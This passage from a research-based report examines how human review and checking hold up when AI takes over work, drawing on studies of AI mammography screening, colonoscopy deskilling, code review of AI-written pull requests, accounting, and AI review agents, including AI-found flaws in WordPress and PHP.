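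Weak evidence suggests that the second reader adds little once the first has AI. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every examination with AI, and cancer detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. They call this similar to the increase in MASAI for women of the same age. But the Spanish study included only 11,998 women and compared them with women screened earlier, so it could easily have missed a modest contribution from the second reader.

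The value of the second reader also depends on how well the AI sorts the examinations, because a weaker system would leave more cancers to a single reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past examinations. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the remaining cancers, about 13% with the old version and 6.5% with the new one.

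The remaining radiologist often overrode the AI's rating. Radiologists were asked to recall every woman whose examination was in the roughly 1% that the AI rated most suspicious, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all of them automatically would have added several hundred recalls, most of them probably false alarms.

### Screening with no human reader

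To save more work, a health service could let the AI clear low-risk examinations by itself. MASAI did not test this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a large German study relevant to this option. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, and two radiologists still read every examination. Each radiologist could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software, which was made by Vara, a company that took part in the study.

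The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one reader used the AI and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same.

The adjustment matters because the radiologists' choice of software distorted the comparison. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis. Without the adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a much smaller difference than with it. MASAI did not have this problem because it was randomised.

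PRAIM is more useful for counting what people and the AI each caught. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had at first seen nothing suspicious. The other radiologist might have flagged some of them, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

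The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. On these figures, human readers caught few cases in the low-risk group that the AI had missed, and they raised many false alarms.

The calculation may undercount those catches, because it includes only cancers that radiologists found despite seeing the software's "normal" tag. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Radiologists who did not use the software found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers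 instead of 20. The numbers are small and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI, so the tag may not explain the difference. Even 36 would be only about 2% of the cancers found in the AI group.

A much larger set of Norwegian records gives a similar figure. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of examinations that an AI system rated least suspicious. This group contained 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or 1.8%. Leaving these examinations unread would have missed about one screening-detected cancer for every 6,700 unread examinations. The group contained another 625 interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found either.

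In some of these catches, the human checker had information that the AI lacked. In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began having one radiologist instead of two read the breast screening examinations that AI rated low-risk. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that radiologists reading alone found 14 cancers in 53,438 low-risk examinations. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could see the earlier images, but the AI could not.

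An auditor who remembers last year's rent catches errors in the same way, but software may be able to do this too. The German software also considers earlier mammograms when they are available, and a similar system might have found some of the Danish cancers. The errors that only a person catches therefore depend partly on what information the AI receives, which a software update can change.

The Danish programme's overall results are good but harder to interpret. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, found that the change cut readings by 33.5%, while detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women and recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%. However, the median time since the previous screening had grown from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumours longer to develop and probably accounts for some of the extra cancers. A later study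 by Lauritzen and colleagues, covering 270,974 women, found that 26.7% of cancers appeared between screenings with AI, compared with 30.3% before. This was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

Removing people from every examination looks much worse in the one simulation that Vejborg describes. It used 114,421 past examinations, with the AI set to find the same share of cancers as the radiologists. False alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Newer software would probably do better, but the result suggests that a large part of radiologists' contribution is recognising when a suspicious area is harmless.

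*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations without a human reader and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI method reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. The trial could not show that this recall rate was acceptably close to the usual one. The German calculation had pointed to fewer recalls, so the effect on false alarms seems to depend on the software and how the programme uses it.

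MASAI's results may also not carry over to other settings. In *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, said that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists may be less safe as the only reader, because they were much more likely to follow a wrong suggestion in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

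Even a good AI system can need adjusting when it moves to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system at 12 British sites without letting it influence care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the score at which the system flags an examination. A programme that had already removed its second readers might have taken longer to notice such a problem.

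### Newspapers that closed their copy desks

Many newspapers have cut or closed their copy desks. The New York Times, for example, eliminated its separate copy desk in 2017 and kept publishing with fewer people checking each article. The change is hard to use as a natural experiment because the errors that got through are hard to measure. Publishing has no equivalent of the interval cancer, an error that comes to light by itself within two years and is recorded in a register.

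Printed corrections are a poor measure of how many errors a newspaper makes. In Maier's follow-up survey, newspapers corrected just under 2% of the stories in which sources found factual errors. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 stories, and closing the copy desk raises the number with a factual error from 500 to 600. At that rate, readers would see about 11 corrected stories instead of 9. If the paper also had fewer staff to answer complaints, the number of corrections could fall even as accuracy got worse.

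A newspaper that closes its copy desk is usually short of money, so it may also lose reporters or ask those who remain to write more. An increase in errors could then come from changes in the reporting rather than the loss of copy editors. A better test would send articles to the people described in them, as Maier did. It would do this before and after the closure, both at that newspaper and at similar ones that kept their desks. The survey would need to continue for more than a few months because the remaining editors might work harder at first and tire later.

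When a firm or journal drops a review stage, the errors that follow may not show how much the reviewers caught, because the work is rarely chosen at random. A software company might first stop reviewing small changes that seem safe. If those changes caused few failures, the company still would not know whether it could stop reviewing changes to its payment system. A journal that stopped using outside reviewers might attract different papers, including some that other journals had rejected. Its articles could then contain more errors even if its reviewers had caught very little.

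### Losing the skill to check

Some losses may appear only after people have worked with AI for a while. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can point out possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps.

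Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at how doctors performed without the software once they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and afterwards did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before the change with the three months after:

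| Colonoscopies | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive when they work without it. This would matter to any workplace that relies on people to step in when the AI fails.

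Critics have questioned whether AI caused the drop. The study did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period, 1,382 compared with 795, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

The results with AI add to these doubts, because doctors using the software found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed the AI's help. A change in patients or workload would explain the lower rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill. The study justifies a proper trial, but the 6-point drop is not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

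MASAI shows no obvious decline, but it was a poor test of one because the radiologists kept practising without AI throughout the trial. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the control group's detection rate among the first 80,033 women as 5.1 per 1,000, close to the final 5.0. The AI group's rate rose from 6.1 to 6.4, and Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have been learning to use the system.

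Once a hospital uses AI for every mammogram, its radiologists will no longer get that unaided practice, but they may still need the skill. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse the mammograms of 342 women in the AI group, and radiologists had to read them in the usual way.

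## Human review where AI produces most of the work

The Swedish screening programme chose to remove a second reader, and many newspapers chose to close their copy desks. A workplace can also lose much of a human check unintentionally, if AI multiplies the work while the number of checkers stays about the same. Each piece then gets less attention, or none. This has already happened in software, where review tools record it.

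### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on the use of its AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

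The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only a silent approval from a person | About 50% | About 50% |
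| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People did more reviewing overall, although they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. On these figures, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before.

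Review became thinner across the whole company as the volume of work grew, but reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

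Careful review didn't get faster either. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, this threshold peaked at about 66 hours and fell in early 2026, but only because more changes skipped review with written human comments, some through a new automatic approval system.

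### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

Reverts, in which programmers withdraw a change they have already merged, grew 1.4-fold per developer while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share than before. If reviewers had been stopping many serious bugs, less review should have raised that share.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The researchers estimated the remaining difference at 0.3 points, which was not significant.

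The researchers interpret these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault and consider it bad enough to withdraw the whole change. A function that charges a few customers the wrong late fee may run for months before anyone notices. Unclear names and duplicated code, which make up much of what reviewers ask programmers to change, rarely cause a revert. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes. If a company adds many safe changes, its revert rate can fall even while its risky changes go wrong more often. The researchers had no records of outages or customers' bug reports, which could have settled whether quality had declined.

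One result points the other way. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have used AI to fix old bugs they had never had time for, or they may have been fixing new bugs that AI had introduced, but the data don't show which. Part of the increase may also come from AI tools writing more consistent pull request titles, which made their bug fixes easier for the researchers to recognise.

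### Tracing a fix back to the change that needed it

The company study could not show what each bug fix repaired. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) linked fixes to the changes that made them necessary. It followed 6,774 AI pull requests that popular open-source projects merged between December 2024 and July 2025, and compared them with 5,044 human ones from the same set of projects.

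The researchers first looked for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. An AI model then judged whether each fix repaired something that the earlier change had introduced. A human annotator checked a sample and found that 90% of the fixes the model had identified were genuine.

Of the 4,505 AI changes with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a verified one. To compare AI and human changes fairly, the researchers used a shorter follow-up period common to both groups. In that period, 3.68% of AI changes and 2.34% of human changes had a verified fix, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merged changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for AI changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

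This is compatible with what He and colleagues found, because their test was too imprecise to detect such a small difference. Authors at the company opened some bug fix in the same project, whatever the fix was for, within a week of 45.5% of all pull requests. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The open-source results would predict an increase of 1.3 points over 30 days, and roughly half that in the first week, when about half of the fixes came. Programmers also usually repair a small bug instead of withdrawing the whole change, so fixes can become more common without more reverts.

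The two studies also looked at different tools. The open-source changes date from before August 2025, whereas the company's developers had much better models by 2026. Most likely, AI changes needed repair somewhat more often than human ones, at least with the earlier tools, and lighter review did not lead to many obvious failures.

A count of fixes still misses any bug that nobody noticed within a month. It can also overstate the gap between AI and human code, because developers who can hand repairs to an agent may fix small bugs they would otherwise have tolerated.

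The same agent that wrote the faulty change opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, and people opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own work. But whoever opened the fix did not necessarily find the bug. For example, a maintainer may have noticed that a page no longer loaded and told the agent to repair it. That fix would count as the agent's, even though a person caught the error.

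Across all projects together, the AI changes that later needed a verified fix had received slightly less review before merging, but this may reflect differences between projects. Within a project, the relationship was reversed, and AI changes with ten times as many review entries had 2.4 times the odds of needing a verified fix. As with the older data from Qt and Chrome, reviewers probably spend longer on changes that already look risky, so this doesn't mean that review causes bugs.

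### Do reviewers get used to AI code?

The company's reviewers had more work than before, but reviewers may also become less careful through habituation, because they have seen many acceptable changes from the same source. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They ordered the 11,429 reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into tenths. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

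Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half gives a smaller change, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who trusted an agent for good reasons would approve more of its work but inspect it just as closely. Yet the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Better code would produce the same pattern, however, because reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write about.

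Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 40 of which contain a bug, and the reviewer catches 30 of the bugs. Some months later, the reviewer approves more changes and comments on fewer:

| | Changes with a bug | Bugs caught | Bugs that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Later, if the reviewer has become careless | 40 | 15 | 25 |
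| Later, if both have happened | 20 | 8 | 12 |

If the reviewer comments only on the bugs they catch, the record looks the same in the second and third rows, although five times as many bugs escape in the third. In the last row, the agent makes half as many mistakes as in the first, but more of them get through. So trust in an agent can be partly justified and still make human review less effective.

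Yu and colleagues tried to rule out some alternative explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were not just seeing shorter changes. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Reviewers who dealt with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, which would be surprising if only one of these agents had improved, but all the main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but reviewers gain experience over time, so the two are hard to separate.

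Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers suggest that the pull requests waited longer in a queue and got less active attention, but nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, so their results don't show that reviewers' catch rates fell. The results are still a reason for concern, especially since experiments on automation bias show how easily people accept a machine's wrong answer. A project could test for a decline by planting similar bugs in AI pull requests early and late in a reviewer's experience.

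Reviewers' self-reports also don't fit simple habituation. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and AI pull requests. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI work. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Respondents may be less strict in practice than they believe, particularly when they are busy.

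### How much AI code a person looks at

Estimates of how much AI code gets a human review vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 AI pull requests on GitHub in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, about 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and a person took a recorded part in 15.9%.

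Many of these projects may never have reviewed much code, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that people stopped checking AI code. In projects that had both AI and human pull requests in the data, the records show a person taking part in 30.1% of the AI ones and 30.8% of the human ones.

| Study | What counted as human review | AI changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | A recorded human comment | 15.9% | Not compared |
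| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | A recorded human comment | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Any human review of a merged change | Approaching 86% | About 86% |
| Bodkin and colleagues, up to mid-2026 | A formal review by someone other than the author | Typically about 8 points lower | About 80% |

The figures in the third row come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of their AI pull requests without any human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the 14% that was normal for pull requests written by people. This is evidence against a steady decline in oversight, although it doesn't show how carefully people read the changes.

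Agarwal and colleagues found that AI code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer or as the author. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40.1% of the AI pull requests. The corresponding share for human pull requests was 21.5%. There is a case for counting the developer either way. They did not write the code and can compare it with what they asked for, but they are the person least likely to notice if the request itself was wrong.

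The last row comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which examined open-source projects run by AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. The gap between AI and human pull requests disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active people probably caused it. The most active accounts, which merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, had much lower review rates, below 30%. Reviewers also wrote far fewer comments per line of code than in early 2024, on both AI and human changes, because contributors were submitting much more code and the same amount of commenting was spread over more lines.

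A pull request without comments may still have been reviewed. Duma and colleagues treat it as unreviewed because they cannot tell whether a maintainer read it and found nothing to say. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the only human response to about half of all pull requests was an approval without comment. He and colleagues count these as reviewed, but they would count as having no human review under Duma and colleagues' rule.

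A record of human review does not prove that somebody checked the code. In the projects with both AI and human pull requests, 25.9% of human comments on AI changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human changes. The remaining comments include detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

### Polished code and missing reasons

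Reviewers describe errors that are hard to see in these counts. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and received 2,590 survey responses from others there. One interviewee recalled an AI change that fixed the reported problem but would almost always have broken how people viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

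AI-generated code changes are difficult to review because they look finished, with tidy code, passing tests and a fluent description. Reviewers used to treat sloppy formatting or a vague description as signs of a careless author, and AI removes these signs without necessarily removing the mistakes. One practitioner in Agarwal and colleagues' collection of articles and online discussions warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others say they have become more suspicious and read AI code as they would the work of an overconfident junior colleague.

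Reviewers also used to adjust their effort to the author. If a colleague had written reliable code for years, a quick look might be enough. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every pull request now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody knows how much of it the colleague wrote or read.

Reviewers also complain that they can't find out why the code is as it is. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct the late-fee function from earlier, and the agent submits this:

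```python
def late_fee(days_late, amount_owed):
    if days_late >= 30 and amount_owed > 5:
        return 25
    return 0
```

The fee now applies on day 30, as it should, but customers who owe $5 or less no longer pay it. If a colleague had written the change, the reviewer could ask about the new condition and might learn that the finance team doesn't pursue such small debts. A developer who only passed on the agent's work may not have noticed the condition, so the reviewer has to ask the finance team whether the rule exists. This kind of error conflicts with facts outside the document, and the author used to be the easiest person to ask about them.

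The survey supports some of these complaints better than others:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The reviewer lacked the author's reasoning | 31% | 33% |

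Many reviewers met authors who could not explain their changes, but reviewers did not report lacking the author's reasoning more often than before. Perhaps AI-written descriptions supply enough explanation in most cases, or reviewers have stopped expecting the author to know. The comparison also relies on people's memories of how review used to be, and only 9% of those invited responded. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviews may have given a more negative picture because the interviewees were mostly developers chosen for having the heaviest review loads.

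Respondents agreed more clearly that the job had changed. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. This could be a sensible division of labour, since programs can find many low-level mistakes. But 62% said review felt less like a chance to mentor the author. Review may therefore do less to spread knowledge of the code, one of the benefits that Microsoft's programmers valued in 2013.

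Missing explanations also move work from the author to the reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) call this "reviewability debt", meaning the reasoning, testing and responsibility that a reviewer has to supply because the author did not. Their respondents were willing to review an AI change if it had a limited scope and a person who could answer for it.

### Accountants who work with AI

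The evidence from accounting looks more encouraging, but there is much less of it. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed more than 200,000 transaction records from 79 small and medium-sized companies on an AI-enabled accounting platform. Accountants who used AI spent less time entering data and more on quality assurance and talking to clients. They also finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner, according to Murray (2025) in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*.

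At the software company, AI used up the reviewers' time, but these accountants seem to have gained time for checking. One reason may be that an accountant's workload depends on how many transactions the clients make. AI can record payments faster without creating more of them, while a coding agent can easily produce three times as many changes. The accountants could lose the extra time if firms give them more clients, and those who used AI already supported more clients per week.

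The study's quality measures also don't show how many errors got through. The AI users kept more detailed accounts, for example by splitting payroll into wages, bonuses and benefits. This makes unusual amounts easier to spot, but the amount in each new category can be wrong. Closing the month a week earlier is convenient, but fewer bills will have arrived by then. If the window cleaner's invoice normally comes on the tenth and the accounts close on the eighth, somebody has to remember to add the cost.

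In Choi and Xie's survey of accountants, 62% of respondents said they worried about errors generated by AI. The survey may not represent accountants in general, because nearly all of the respondents used software from the researchers' partner firm, according to a blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

The transaction records show that accountants stepped in selectively, when the AI reported low confidence in its answer. This saves time, but the human check then depends on how well the confidence scores identify errors. Suppose the software marks 100 of 1,000 transactions as uncertain, and misclassifies 30 of those and 18 of the other 900. An accountant who checks only the uncertain ones, and corrects every mistake among them, still misses 18 of the 48 errors.

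Those 18 are also likely to include the errors a firm most needs a person to catch. The $4,800 cleaning invoice has a familiar supplier, a clear description and a plausible amount, so nothing about it would lower the software's confidence. Only someone who knows about the phone call would question the entry.

The companies in the records had chosen to use AI and may already have differed from other companies, so Choi and Xie also ran an experiment. They planned to recruit about 300 accountants for tasks such as classifying transactions, some with AI help and some without. AI assistance made classification more accurate on average, but relying on suggestions that went against the consensus could raise the risk of error. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists in a similar way.

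Murray reports that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept answers the software had flagged as uncertain, and that they also gained less from using AI. Differences in diligence probably don't fully explain this. A warning that a classification may be wrong is of little use to someone who doesn't know the right one. A senior accountant may remember, for example, that a particular client always charges warehouse cleaning to the warehouse.

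A firm might therefore have senior staff check the AI's work and give the software the tasks juniors used to do. That could work well for some years, but juniors have traditionally learned what normal accounts look like by doing those tasks. MIT Sloan, describing the same research, asks how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. These accountants may never acquire the skill, which is a different problem from the possible loss of skill among experienced doctors. Today's senior staff learned the work before these tools existed, so a future senior with the same years of experience may not check the software as well.

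## AI systems as checkers

If people lack the time or skill to check AI's work, other AI systems could do some of the checking, as they already do in software. In the open-source projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI and human pull requests, AI agents alone reviewed 53% of the human-written pull requests that got any review.

### The case for AI checkers

The best argument for AI checkers is that people miss so much. Journal reviewers and programmers overlooked most of the errors that researchers planted. At the company that set out to double its output, about a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by 2026. An AI reviewer can be useful for those pull requests even if it's worse than a careful colleague, because they would otherwise get no review.

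AI checks are also cheap enough to repeat many times on the same work. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the security firm Searchlight Cyber had an OpenAI model search the source code of WordPress, software for running websites. In just over ten hours and for about $25, the model found a flaw and worked out how an attacker could use it to run their own code on the server. A project could afford to repeat such a search before every release.

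Adding an AI check is safer than replacing a person with one. An extra check can waste people's time or make them less careful, but somebody is still looking for the errors that only a person would notice. Replacement makes sense if the errors only the AI catches matter more than those that are missed without the person, as seems to have been the case in Swedish breast screening.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of reviewers who used AI said it had made their reviews better and 4% said worse, while 68% said faster and 11% said slower. But they reported slightly more difficulty than other reviewers in keeping up with the volume of pull requests, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

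### What review agents say and how often authors act on it

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. They counted how often reviewers proposed replacement code and how often the author adopted it, meaning that the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. The adoption rates look terrible for AI, but the number of adopted suggestions doesn't:

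| | Human reviewers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted | About 14,500 | About 14,600 |
| Suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Number adopted | About 330 | About 5,500 |

The agents contributed as many adopted suggestions as the human reviewers, although the human reviews go back to 2022 and the agents arrived much later. They contributed about 17 times as many adopted suggestions for defects. That ratio exaggerates the agents' lead, because a person who finds a bug often describes it and leaves the code's author to write the fix. Replacement code appeared in 21% of the conversations that people started, compared with 57% of those that agents started.

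The agents' catches also took more of the code authors' attention. For every AI suggestion they adopted, authors had to deal with five they did not adopt, compared with less than one for human suggestions. Adopted AI suggestions made the code longer and more complex than adopted human ones did. Some of the added code may be a useful extra check on a value, but longer code is harder to change later.

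*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 AI comments and found that people had marked 72.9% of Copilot's, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's as resolved. These figures are higher than the 16.6% adoption rate, but a developer can mark a comment as resolved after fixing the problem or after deciding to ignore it. The true share of useful comments probably lies between the adoption rate and these figures, since an author may also fix a problem in a different way from the one the agent proposed.

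Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice. Of the other 356, the largest group (112) concerned code that was intentionally written that way. In one case, an agent flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. In 64 of the 112, the reason depended on project circumstances that the agent could not see. Another 67 suggestions were wrong, including four in which the agent had invented something, such as nonexistent setup steps. These proportions are only a rough guide, because developers had replied to just 7% of the unresolved comments.

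Human reviewers also ask questions to understand the code, which the agents rarely did. Over 95% of the agents' comments in Zhong and colleagues' data proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author was removing something. Such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, which the code alone may not show.

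### A vendor's figures and an independent study

Companies that sell review agents report much better results. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) quotes a survey of 609 developers by Qodo, one such company. Qodo reports that 81% of those who used AI review saw quality improve, and that 80% of pull requests received no human comments once AI review was switched on. But many pull requests get no comments anyway, and a missing comment doesn't show that the AI caught what a person would have.

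Chowdhury and Ferdous compared 281 pull requests that had comments only from AI agents to 1,176 that had comments only from people. Projects merged 45.2% of the AI-only group and 68.4% of the human-only group. The researchers conclude that the agents cannot effectively replace human reviewers.

That may be true, but the merge rates are weak evidence for it. None of the pull requests reviewed by agents alone had an approval or a formal request for changes, so a person still had to decide what to do with them. If no maintainer was interested in a change, it would get only automatic comments and then be abandoned, however good those comments were. A good reviewer also stops bad changes, so a lower merge rate isn't necessarily a bad sign.

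The researchers blame irrelevant comments for some of the failures. Judging mainly by keywords, they found that at most 30% of the comments mentioned a serious problem in 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only AI reviews. But they did not score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as irrelevant. None of these studies counted the bugs that each kind of reviewer missed, which a project would most want to know before replacing one with the other.

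### The PHP flaws

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that AI was the first to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes for both on October 21, 2026. In *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, Sabin (2026) writes that the flaws had existed for decades and that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model. Sabin also writes that the discovery proves AI can find critical flaws that people missed.

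The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws worked. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid, which an attacker could exploit to run their own code on the server without a password. The second flaw was similar in that an error at the wrong point could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

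People had partly noticed the first flaw before the security firm Calif reported it. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) traces the history to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw involving the memory limit. In 2020, somebody reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files when it ran out of memory, but little came of the report.

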